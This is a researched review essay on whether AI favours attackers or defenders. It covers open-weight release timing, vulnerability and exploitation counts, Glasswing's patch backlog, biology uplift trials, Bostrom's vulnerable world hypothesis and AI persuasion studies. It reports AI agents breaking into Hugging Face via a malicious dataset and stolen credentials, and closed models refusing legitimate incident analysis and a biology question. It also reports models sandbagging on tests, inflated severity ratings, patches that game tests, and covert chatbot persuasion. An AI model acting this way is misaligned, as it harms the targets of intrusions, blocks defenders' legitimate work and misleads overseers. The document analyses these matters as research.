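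There is better evidence that safeguards can obstruct defenders, though it comes from hosted models. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's staff wanted AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. Commey recounts that the commercial models they tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the job with GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the evidence in-house. Hugging Face recommended having a vetted model of one's own ready for such cases, but did not conclude that hosted models should drop their safeguards. We can't tell from one incident how often this happens, and nobody has compared hosted and open-weight models on the same evidence.

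### When another developer ends the window

The two calculations conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Landolt and colleagues ask how much a gap between defenders and attackers is worth while it lasts, whereas Commey asks how long it is likely to last. In Landolt and colleagues' game, attackers stay on the old model until the developer gives them access to the new one. They leave competition between developers to future work. But someone else's open-weight release can end the gap at any time, and the original developer can't prevent it.

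The best window of 168 days, or about five and a half months, falls within the lag of 4 to 7 months that AISI measured in hacking. The two figures measure different things, so this overlap doesn't show that the window is about as long as it needs to be. AISI's lag starts when a closed model is released, and it covers only models weaker than Mythos Preview. The 168 days start when selected defenders get a model that nobody else has, and the figure depends on an assumed penalty for delay. Skilled attackers might also steal a model before any open-weight equivalent exists, or need months after the open-weight model's release to set up the hardware.

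The lag still limits how long a window can be useful. If a good substitute appears after four months, the last six or seven weeks of a 24-week window hold back only those who can't use the substitute. Some of them would be opportunists without the hardware to run it, but others would be defenders.

Mythos Preview may already be an example. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) gives 7 April 2026 as the date Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, so a 24-week window would have lasted until 22 September. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, to late August, which was still more than three weeks before that window would have ended. In early June, Anthropic wrote that it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

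Whether GLM-5.3 ended the window depends on what counts as an adequate substitute. Fasano and colleagues say that, like Mythos Preview, it can build complete exploits without human help, and Lambert thinks so too. But on Epoch AI's combined hacking index, it is level with closed models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. That was the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model, but still behind the leading models. GLM-5.3 may therefore be a good substitute for writing exploits but a poor one for running a whole intrusion. Commey's definition allows for this, since it requires a substitute to be adequate only for a particular capability.

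Society also can't rely on developers to choose the right length for the head start. Landolt and colleagues worry that a developer will release too early, because waiting hurts the developer but mostly protects others. Commey points out that a developer might also restrict access for too long, since controlled access brings in subscriptions and keeps customers dependent. Which motive is stronger probably depends on the business. A company that sells access to its model has more reason to keep it closed than one that wants its model to become an industry standard.

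### What nobody has measured

Commey lists six quantities that a decision about a real release would need and that nobody has measured:

1. How long skilled attackers take to get an adequate substitute by any route.
2. How long different kinds of defenders take to get one they can legally use, and what it costs them.
3. How long defenders take to turn access into tested protection that is actually in place.
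4. How many attackers only become active because a model is freely available, and how much harm they do.
5. How much extra protection comes from letting many more defenders take part, and whether a given capability is cheaper to turn into an attack or into a defence.
6. How often hosted models refuse legitimate security work, how long an exemption takes, and whether sensitive evidence can stay with the defender.

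Defenders could record the third quantity most easily, because they know when they received a model and when they installed each fix. The first is much harder to observe, because a state agency that has stolen a model has strong reasons to keep the theft secret. AISI's lag is the closest public figure, but it would not reflect such a theft.

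## What has happened so far in software security

Software security is the best available test of these arguments because attackers and defenders both use AI there and several organisations publish counts. Flaws found, fixed and exploited need to be counted separately because the three numbers grew at very different rates in 2026.

### Finding flaws

A flaw reported in a published program usually gets a number in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals. Another counter, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 a day later, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Most of the growth came late in the year. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) lists 4,275 CVEs for January and 17,223 for November. The share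 rated high or critical also rose, from 41% in 2025 to 50% in the first eleven months of 2026.

Software updates have grown too. *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little* (Wilson, 2026) mentions up to 1,000 bug fixes in a single recent update.

Josh Bressers of VulnCheck thinks AI-assisted searching accounts for most of the rise. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, his colleague Patrick Garrity (2026) could attribute only 1,061 flaws to AI by name, equal to about 3% of the CVEs published in the first half of the year. Both could be right if most people who search with AI don't mention it in their reports, but then Bressers' claim would rest on informed judgement rather than a count.

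Part of the growth comes from changes in how vulnerabilities are recorded. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026), whose forecast for the year was out of date by September, notes that GitHub and VulnCheck both expanded their cataloguing and added old records. More organisations can also now issue CVE numbers. Nobody has separated these effects from the effect of AI. But a fourfold rise between January and November seems too large and sudden to come from recording changes alone.

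Most CVEs also record flaws that somebody chose to report. A flaw that a criminal gang finds and keeps secret enters the catalogue only when someone else finds it or catches the gang using it. The surge is therefore mainly evidence that defenders are searching harder. It can't show how many flaws remain, the number that mattered most in the scaling models.

### What happened to Anthropic's findings

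Project Glasswing, the early-access programme for Claude Mythos Preview, is the best-documented case of what happens after AI finds a flaw. Anthropic runs its own search of open-source software alongside its partners' work and publishes the results on a dashboard. Anthropic (2026) gave these figures for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
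| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by a maintainer | 3,635 |
| Patched by a maintainer | 629 |

Only about one candidate in six has had an outside review. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without one, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. It acknowledges that these reports may include false alarms. Anthropic says in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that its capacity to check findings by hand is the bottleneck.

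VulnCheck's reading is much harsher. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) counts only 217 findings marked as fixed in the dashboard's ledger, which has one coded entry per finding. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives the rest of the breakdown: 4,866 reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed, 193 not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn. According to VulnCheck, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings between early September and early November and marked only 15 more as fixed.

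The 217 is too low as a count of repairs. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared the two sets of figures and found that the larger number, 629, includes every reported flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, whether or not the maintainer answered the report. By that measure, repairs didn't stall in the autumn. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) put the total at 421 in early September, so maintainers patched about 200 more flaws over the next two months. Neither figure includes what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and advertises its own products at the end of its post.

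Even on the more generous count, reports are arriving far faster than fixes. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches, according to a copy of the dashboard's text on the security mailing list Openwall (2026). Over the next 164 days it reported about 21 flaws a day while maintainers patched about three. The number of reported but unpatched flaws tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,458.

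Some of the reports in that backlog are false. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that were public by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were low-severity vulnerabilities, and nine were still awaiting assessment. Maintainers have to spend time checking false reports, which can delay their work on real ones. In October curl stopped accepting private reports of minor flaws and asked people to post them publicly, so that more volunteers could help.

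Maintainers also disagree with Claude about severity. In one analysis that KIberblick mentions, Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. The same tendency to give high severity ratings may partly explain the rising share of severe flaws in the CVE catalogue.

Other programmes have had a larger share of their findings fixed. The security company Trail of Bits, which sends patches with its reports, lists 2,036 potential bugs in 70 projects. Maintainers had accepted fixes for 466 of them, or 23%, and were considering another 213. KIberblick, which runs a much smaller scanning project, checks each finding before reporting it and supplies evidence. It has reported 120 flaws and says 80% of them have fixes. These programmes chose different software and started at different times, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, they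 are consistent with the idea that maintainers' time limits how many flaws get fixed, because reports that needed less work from maintainers led to fixes more often.

AI could in principle write the missing patches, but it is less reliable at this than at finding flaws. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six serious, complicated flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and left the program's normal behaviour unchanged. Both models had a low success rate. They often closed only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, or added a check that passed the tests without removing the cause. The sample was small, and the models would presumably have done better on easier flaws. But writing and testing patches were the two steps that mattered most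 in Landolt and colleagues' game, so a weakness there is bad for defenders.

### The Firefox fixes

In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities it had fixed in all of 2025, according to Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*. Mozilla then tried an early version of Mythos Preview, and Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities found in that first trial.

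Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, said that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He added that teams might have to put everything else aside to get there. The security expert Bruce Schneier also thinks the technology favours defenders, if they can write patches and get them to users quickly (Schneier, 2026, *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*).

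Firefox meets that condition unusually well. Mozilla employs people who know the code, and its engineers connected the model to a testing system they already had. It can fix its own browser without a volunteer's permission, and most copies of Firefox update themselves. Few of the 680 projects on Anthropic's list have all these advantages.

The 271 fixes could cover most of the serious flaws in Firefox or a small fraction of them, so they don't show how close Mozilla is to winning. The number of new flaws a stronger model finds in the same code a year later would be more informative. If that number falls sharply, the flaws are running out. Some of the 271 may also have been impossible to exploit in practice, which is why Wilson objects to counting fixes.

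### Exploiting flaws

VulnCheck keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. It says the share of recorded flaws that end up on this list has held at about 1.4%. At that share, a doubling of recorded flaws would mean twice as many exploited flaws.

The actual increase so far is somewhat smaller, because a larger share of CVEs was exploited in 2025. By mid-November, VulnCheck had listed 1,363 exploited flaws for 2026, 54% more than the 884 for the whole of 2025 (VulnCheck, 2026). The 2025 total was about 1.8% of that year's CVEs. If the average pace holds, 2026 will end with about 1,570 exploited flaws, 78% more than 2025.

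The pace rose after June, however. Garrity counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, which leaves 868 of the November total for the following four and a half months.

| Period | New CVEs | Newly exploited flaws | Exploited flaws per month | Exploited as a share of CVEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | About 48,000 | 884 | 74 | 1.8% |
| January to June 2026 | About 35,000 | 495 | 83 | 1.4% |
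| 1 July to 13 November 2026 | About 65,000 | 868 | 194 | 1.3% |

In July Garrity called the effect of AI on exploitation modest, which was reasonable because exploited flaws had risen by 10% from the previous half-year while CVEs had risen by 45%. He warned that flaws are often exploited months after publication and that it was too early to know whether exploitation would catch up. If the two VulnCheck totals are comparable, it has since started to catch up. The monthly number of exploited flaws more than doubled after June, growing at almost the same rate as the number of CVEs.

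Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that combines VulnCheck's list with several others, showed only 674 exploited flaws for the first eight months of 2026. That would mean more than half of VulnCheck's 1,363 came in the following ten weeks. Attackers may have sped up that much, or VulnCheck may have added a batch of older cases, since such lists date a flaw by when it was listed, not when the attacks began. Zero Day Clock also omits the ratio of exploited to published flaws, because bookkeeping inflates only the number published. The 1.4% is therefore a poor measure of danger, and the number of exploited flaws is a better one.

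Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published at the end of September, uses a much smaller set of cases but finds the same trend. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that it counted 141 flaws disclosed and exploited between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. At that rate, the total for 2026 would be about two thirds higher than for 2025.

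Google's analysts attribute the increase to attackers who quickly exploit flaws that already have patches, and did not see a flood of new zero-days. One of them, Kelli Vanderlee, thinks attackers may find it easier to have AI compare the old and new versions of a program than to search for unknown flaws. VulnCheck's figures are consistent with this. The share of exploited flaws that attackers were using on or before the day of publication fell from 29% in 2025 to 23% in the first half of 2026. A patch can reveal the flaw it fixes, so more patches also give attackers more hints.

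So far the flaws that AI finds are no more dangerous than others. Attackers had exploited 14 of Garrity's 1,061 flaws, or 1.3%. By November VulnCheck had traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, and attackers had exploited two of them. One was a flaw in Ghost, a program for publishing blogs and newsletters, that let an outsider read a site's database.

### How quickly each side moves

Published figures on how quickly attackers exploit software flaws differ widely. VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. An adviser at Recorded Future told Carrier Management (2026) that the average time to exploit a flaw had fallen from 72 hours to 24. These figures can't describe the same set of flaws measured from the same starting point, because half of VulnCheck's cases took 80 days or longer. CrowdStrike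 measured from the publication of working attack code and found that 88% of the attacks that used such code began within 48 hours.

The fall to 80 days could have happened without attackers becoming quicker. When twice as many new flaws appear, attackers have more new ones to choose from, so the typical exploited flaw is younger. Of the flaws published in the first half of 2026, attackers exploited about 200 within 31 days, almost the same number as in 2024 and 2025.

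Defenders have been getting slower at installing patches. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) summarises a yearly study of data breaches by the telecoms company Verizon, in which the median time to install a patch rose from 32 days to 43. Attackers, meanwhile, were using a substantial minority of the exploited flaws within 31 days. Tenable was writing when 2026 had only about 21,500 CVEs, so Verizon's data come from before most of the surge. Installation times may have risen further since, because companies have far more patches to install.

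Some organisations are fixing flaws faster in response. Canonical, which makes the Linux system Ubuntu, moved to updates every two weeks because AI was finding so many bugs, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026). In June the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days. CISA ranks flaws by whether attackers can reach the system from the internet, whether they already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack and how much control it gives them. With 17,000 new CVEs a month, fixing the most dangerous flaws first probably helps more than trying to install every fix sooner.

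None of these figures measures damage. Verizon found that attackers got in by exploiting flaws in 31% of breaches, more than by any other method, but a breach can cost a company nothing or ruin it. The FBI's loss figures cover all internet crime and end in 2025. A 54% rise in the number of exploited flaws could accompany a much larger rise in losses, or no rise if attackers are using more flaws against the same victims.

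### The Hugging Face break-in from the defender's side

In July 2026 Hugging Face responded to an intrusion carried out entirely by AI agents. It did not know at the time that the agents were part of an internal OpenAI evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reported their origin five days after Hugging Face first described the intrusion.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the attack and the company's response. The agents had uploaded a dataset that made one of the company's servers run their code. From there they collected passwords and access keys and spread through several internal groups of machines over a weekend. Hugging Face already used a language model to sort through its security alerts, and the pattern across several of them revealed the intrusion. Staff then had to work out which of the agents' actions had done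 real damage and which were decoys.

After closed models refused to analyse the log of more than 17,000 actions, the team ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and used it to reconstruct the sequence of events and identify the stolen credentials. This took hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face fixed the two weaknesses that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. It also changed its alert system so that serious alerts reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. It found no sign of tampering with the models it hosts for the public.

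The incident shows that safeguards on closed models can block a legitimate defender during an emergency, and that an open-weight model was good enough for this job. Without a comparison, we can't tell whether a closed model with its safeguards lifted would have been faster or more accurate, or whether a smaller open-weight model would have been enough. We also don't know whether advance approval from a provider would have prevented the refusals. The company has an interest in the conclusion, since its business depends on open models.

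Few companies could have copied the response. Hugging Face employs AI specialists and already had suitable hardware. One reader asked under its post whether a business without a large server would be helpless in the same position. Another replied that four small desktop machines could run GLM-5.2 for this purpose. That setup is cheap for a technology company, but a dentist's office wouldn't have one available.

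### Who gets the benefit

After the break-in, Hugging Face's CEO, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". One concern, however, is that better tools will mainly protect organisations that were already well protected. Small organisations and unmaintained software would then face stronger attackers with the same defences as before.

Anthropic's free scanning service, *OSS Scanner* (2026), accepts established projects that are critical to many users and can already keep up with reports of serious flaws. New projects usually don't qualify. These rules are sensible, because a hundred extra reports would only hurt a volunteer who can't deal with the ten already waiting, but they unintentionally direct help towards the projects that are coping. Anthropic also widened access to its models for security work, merging its programmes into three tiers in October.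 Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that experts welcomed the faster discovery but saw repair as the bottleneck.

Attackers favour software that its owners tend to neglect. A third of the flaws that Garrity found newly exploited in the first half of 2026 were in content management systems, the programs that run ordinary websites, and especially in WordPress plugins. He says this is a larger share than in the past. A typical victim might be a small shop whose website a freelancer built years ago. Attackers also often target network equipment such as routers and firewalls, some of which no longer receives patches from its maker.

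Small organisations mostly run software that somebody else maintains, so the worry about them is partly overstated. A small shop gets the same Firefox fixes as a bank, automatically and for free, but it lacks protection for its old plugin and its router. Makers of widely used products could close much of this gap through automatic updates, without the shop using an AI tool itself. Abandoned software has no maker to update it, and the only safe fix may be to replace it.

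### Which pattern fits

If defenders had a general advantage, there would be fewer exploited flaws, a shrinking backlog and repeated searches that find less each time. Instead, exploited flaws and the backlog have both grown, and nobody has published data on whether repeated searches find less. Firefox is the most promising exception.

There has been no surge of zero-days. One would expect a surge if attackers were winning outright, since they would be finding flaws before defenders did. Attackers have gained mainly in the period between a patch's release and its installation, when defenders lose for reasons that have little to do with which side has the better model.

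A Red Queen race best describes what has happened so far. Defenders are finding far more flaws than before and fixing many of them, attackers are also exploiting more of them, and neither side shows signs of stopping. But in a pure Red Queen race neither side ends up worse off, and the 54% rise suggests that defenders as a whole were somewhat worse off in 2026. This judgement is tentative because there are no loss figures, and the autumn's jump in exploited flaws could turn out to be a change in record-keeping.

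The figures are also a weak test of what happens when both sides have similar tools, because for most of the year the strongest hacking models were available only to selected defenders or behind safeguards. GLM-5.3, the first open-weight model that some researchers compare with Mythos Preview, became available for download in late August. Exploitation seems to have accelerated at about the same time, but so did the publication of flaws and patches, and no public count records which model an attacker used. GLM-5.3 will have been available for six months in February 2027, and many of the attacks from that period will become known only months later.

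## Harms for which the equilibrium argument is weakest

A company that loses data to hackers in March can restore its backups, fix the flaw and be harder to rob in April. The argument that attackers and defenders will settle into an equilibrium relies on cycles like this one. It needs four conditions:

1. The contest repeats, so both sides can learn from earlier rounds.
2. Defenders survive the rounds they lose.
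3. Defenders can put a countermeasure in place before the losses become intolerable.
4. Whoever could build the defence can afford it and gains from it.

Hacking usually meets the first two conditions, and it meets the other two where someone maintains the software and users install the patches. Biological weapons, persuasion, fraud and sexual abuse imagery each fit at least one of the four conditions poorly.

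### When one success is enough

Suppose defenders stop 99% of attempts. A bank that faces 100 attempted frauds would then lose money about once, and it could absorb the loss. If 100 groups each tried to start a pandemic, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. A 99% failure rate would make theft unprofitable for most thieves, but it might not discourage someone who wants to kill as many people as possible and needs to succeed only once.

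Biological defences are also slow compared with software patches, which a company can send to its users in a day. Scientists in China published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020. That December, Britain authorised the first vaccine to have passed a large trial. No earlier vaccine for a new disease had come so quickly, but about 1.5 million people had already died, and most of the world still had to wait months for a dose.

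The equilibrium argument is weakest for diseases that spread from person to person. Some biological attacks would leave defenders time to adapt. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, killing five people, and the US government then spent heavily on biological defence. The damage stayed limited because anthrax hardly ever spreads between people.

### How much models help novices

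*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether language models help unskilled people with laboratory work. The study was a randomised controlled trial of 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that used a harmless virus to stand in for the steps of making a dangerous one. Half had only the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers.

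| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| The same, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Chance could easily explain the difference in the first row. Models seem to have helped with growing cells, which the group with models did about six days sooner on average. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the group with models reached the step. After pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

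The trial makes large help from the models of mid-2025 unlikely, but it can't rule out moderate help. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the group with model access to finish the core tasks. So few participants finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. Participants also didn't have to do some of the hardest parts of a real project, such as buying materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps together.

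Novices gain far more when the work is done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts working without models on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often scored even higher on their own, so the novices weren't using them to their full potential. However, ten people did all the shorter written questions, so that part of the result depends on very few participants.

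*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reviews the evidence up to July 2026 and finds the same split. Models greatly improve what novices can find out, but their help over the whole path to a weapon is small and uncertain, and newer models haven't always helped more than older ones. The paper adds that a model may detect that it is being tested and perform below its ability, which would make such trials understate the risk.

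### Materials and laboratory skill

Sceptics think that materials and tacit knowledge, the know-how people pick up only by doing, remain the bottleneck. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attacks failed. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes a family of medium-sized open-weight models, leaves biological weapons out of its test of what an attacker could make at home, on the grounds that they require specialised equipment. Quite a few scientists consider existing precautions sufficient, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026). Leading AI developers and government institutes, however, now treat a major AI-enabled biological or chemical attack as a credible concern, according to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026).

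Two replies come from SecureBio, the non-profit that helped test gpt-oss. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak protection. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the advice that models gave people in the 2025 trial and found that it was often wrong, so poor manual skill wasn't the only reason for failure. Models from 2026 give more accurate advice.

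The transcripts provide the stronger of these two replies because they identify a specific obstacle that has since shrunk, but they don't show how large the remaining obstacles are. Someone would have to repeat the trial with 2026 models to find out, and even that wouldn't test whether people could obtain the materials, because the trial supplies them.

The number of people who try matters as much as how skilled they are. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 groups attempt a catastrophic attack over ten years and each has a 0.1% chance of success. The chance of at least one success is then 2%. If models make each group 1.4 times as likely to succeed, it rises to 2.8%. If easy access to models also leads five times as many groups to try, it rises to 13%. A trial with volunteers can't measure how many more groups would try. According to MIT Technology Review, Anthropic has acknowledged that some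 users asked its models how to make dangerous pathogens, but asking is far short of attempting an attack.

### What is known about open-weight models in biology

Hong and colleagues used closed models without the classifiers that normally screen requests, so participants' access was closer to what a person gets from downloaded weights. GPT-5 became available to participants in the last weeks of the trial, and by January 2026 the open-weight Kimi K2.5 had almost matched GPT-5's general ability. The trial may therefore be a rough guide to what open-weight models offered in early 2026, but it is out of date for Kimi K3.

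Direct tests are scarce. Wallace and colleagues found that OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss did no better than o3 on most biology tests. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compared the company's first open-weight model, Beam, with Kimi K3. Ten novices worked with each model on planning, with no laboratory work, and the company saw no material uplift. In groups of ten, one unusually good or bad participant can change the result. Comparing two models also tests only the marginal risk of one over the other, so it can't show how much either adds to an internet search.

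The Apertus developers removed their model's refusals and asked it for help with other weapons, such as chemical ones. It produced realistic-looking instructions that were too incomplete to follow and contained only information already on the web. This is reassuring for a medium-sized model, but it is little evidence of what a model several times as capable would produce.

The availability of open-weight models matters more when closed models refuse more requests. Almost 90% of Zhang and colleagues' participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from closed models despite their safeguards, so at that time an attacker gained little by switching to a model that never refuses. Developers of closed models have since become stricter. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), an expert graded several models' answers to one legitimate question about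 preparing clinical samples. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 85% and Claude Opus 5 scored 75%, while the newer Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer. One question isn't enough to rank the models, but the refusal shows that stricter safeguards can also block legitimate work. Biologists and attackers alike can turn to open-weight models when a closed model refuses.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

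In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers what would happen if a technology made mass killing easy. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Nuclear weapons turned out to be grey because they need material that is very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

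The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. In the semi-anarchic condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people have many different motives, with a few willing to destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves.

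Bostrom describes several ways in which the world could be vulnerable. For the one most relevant to open weights, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A future technology may allow a small group to cause mass destruction with materials that are easy to get.
2. Among billions of people, some will want to use it whatever the penalty.
3. Threats of punishment don't stop those people, and censorship fails because others will rediscover the idea.
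4. Civilisation is then safe only if every state can detect and stop nearly all attempts in advance.

A technology that is destructive enough could threaten civilisation even if it is not very easy to use. If five semi-skilled people could make a disease capable of killing billions with a year's work, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years, because one such team would be enough to destroy it. For the same reason, halving the number of people who want mass destruction might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10%.

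This also responds to the argument from history. Anyone who survives to write about past inventions can't have drawn a black ball, so the historical record will always look reassuring. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

#### The price of prevention

To show what prevention might require, Bostrom imagines that everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings in real time and alerts an official to suspicious activity. He calculates that at $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1% of world GDP. The total for today's 8.3 billion people would be about $1.2 trillion a year.

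The dangers of such a system matter more than its financial cost. Bostrom concedes that it could protect dictators from rebellion and let an intolerant majority hunt down everyone else. The global institutions that would make every state take part could also fall into the wrong hands, leaving no better-run country to learn from. He doesn't conclude that the benefits outweigh these dangers.

False alarms would be a serious problem too. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon regardless of the consequences. One in a million would be about 8,300 people worldwide. A system that caught all of them and wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000 would flag 830,000 innocent people, or 100 for each real plotter. Bostrom expects strong public support for jailing people at that ratio after the loss of a few great cities, but such support is hard to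 imagine beforehand.

#### Objections

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is moving towards cheap mass destruction. According to a summary of Hanson (2018) in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, he also sees dangers in relying too heavily on governance. The first point matters more, because the case for drastic measures depends on how likely a black ball is, and nobody has a good way to estimate that. The hypothesis also sets no date, so a century without a catastrophe would not refute it.

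In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects to Bostrom's urn metaphor. He argues that researchers don't draw inventions at random and could map in advance which lines of research lead to dangerous ones, then avoid them. This would be much cheaper than watching everybody, but a good map would also show attackers what to research. Bostrom describes the same difficulty for a physicist who discovers a bomb that is easy to make and can't persuade colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why.

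Ćirković also objects that repression can create the people whom surveillance is supposed to catch. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who loses her father to a mob during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. The mechanism is plausible, though a novel can't show how common it is. If Ćirković is right, a surveillance system like Bostrom's would lead to more attempted attacks but make each one less likely to succeed, so the number that succeed could rise or fall.

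Nothing in the biological evidence suggests that Kimi K3 is a black ball. The hypothesis still matters for open weights because publishing them is one of the few decisions in AI that, like drawing a ball from the urn, can't be undone.

### Persuasion

People cannot be patched the way a browser can, because someone who has seen through one lie can still believe the next. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) measured how well AI persuades people in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The human persuaders included the top tenth of entrants in a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition.

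| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 |
| Best tournament entrants | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 to 14 |

The AI beat even the coached debaters, who had practised against it and seen what it would have said in their place. Its advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims changed more minds, and participants could hardly tell the accurate claims from the inaccurate ones.

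In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and the professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. Among people who answered again 5 to 10 months later, the shift caused by AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and there was no longer a detectable shift from human persuaders. This makes political persuasion somewhat less worrying, since political opinions matter mostly when people vote, but it doesn't make fraud less worrying, because the money is gone even if the victim has second thoughts the next day.

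#### Open and covert persuasion

People in these experiments had agreed to have the conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion that people hadn't asked for. The researchers built a chatbot, which 3,160 Americans used for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the researchers secretly told some participants' chatbots to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants kept the normal version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

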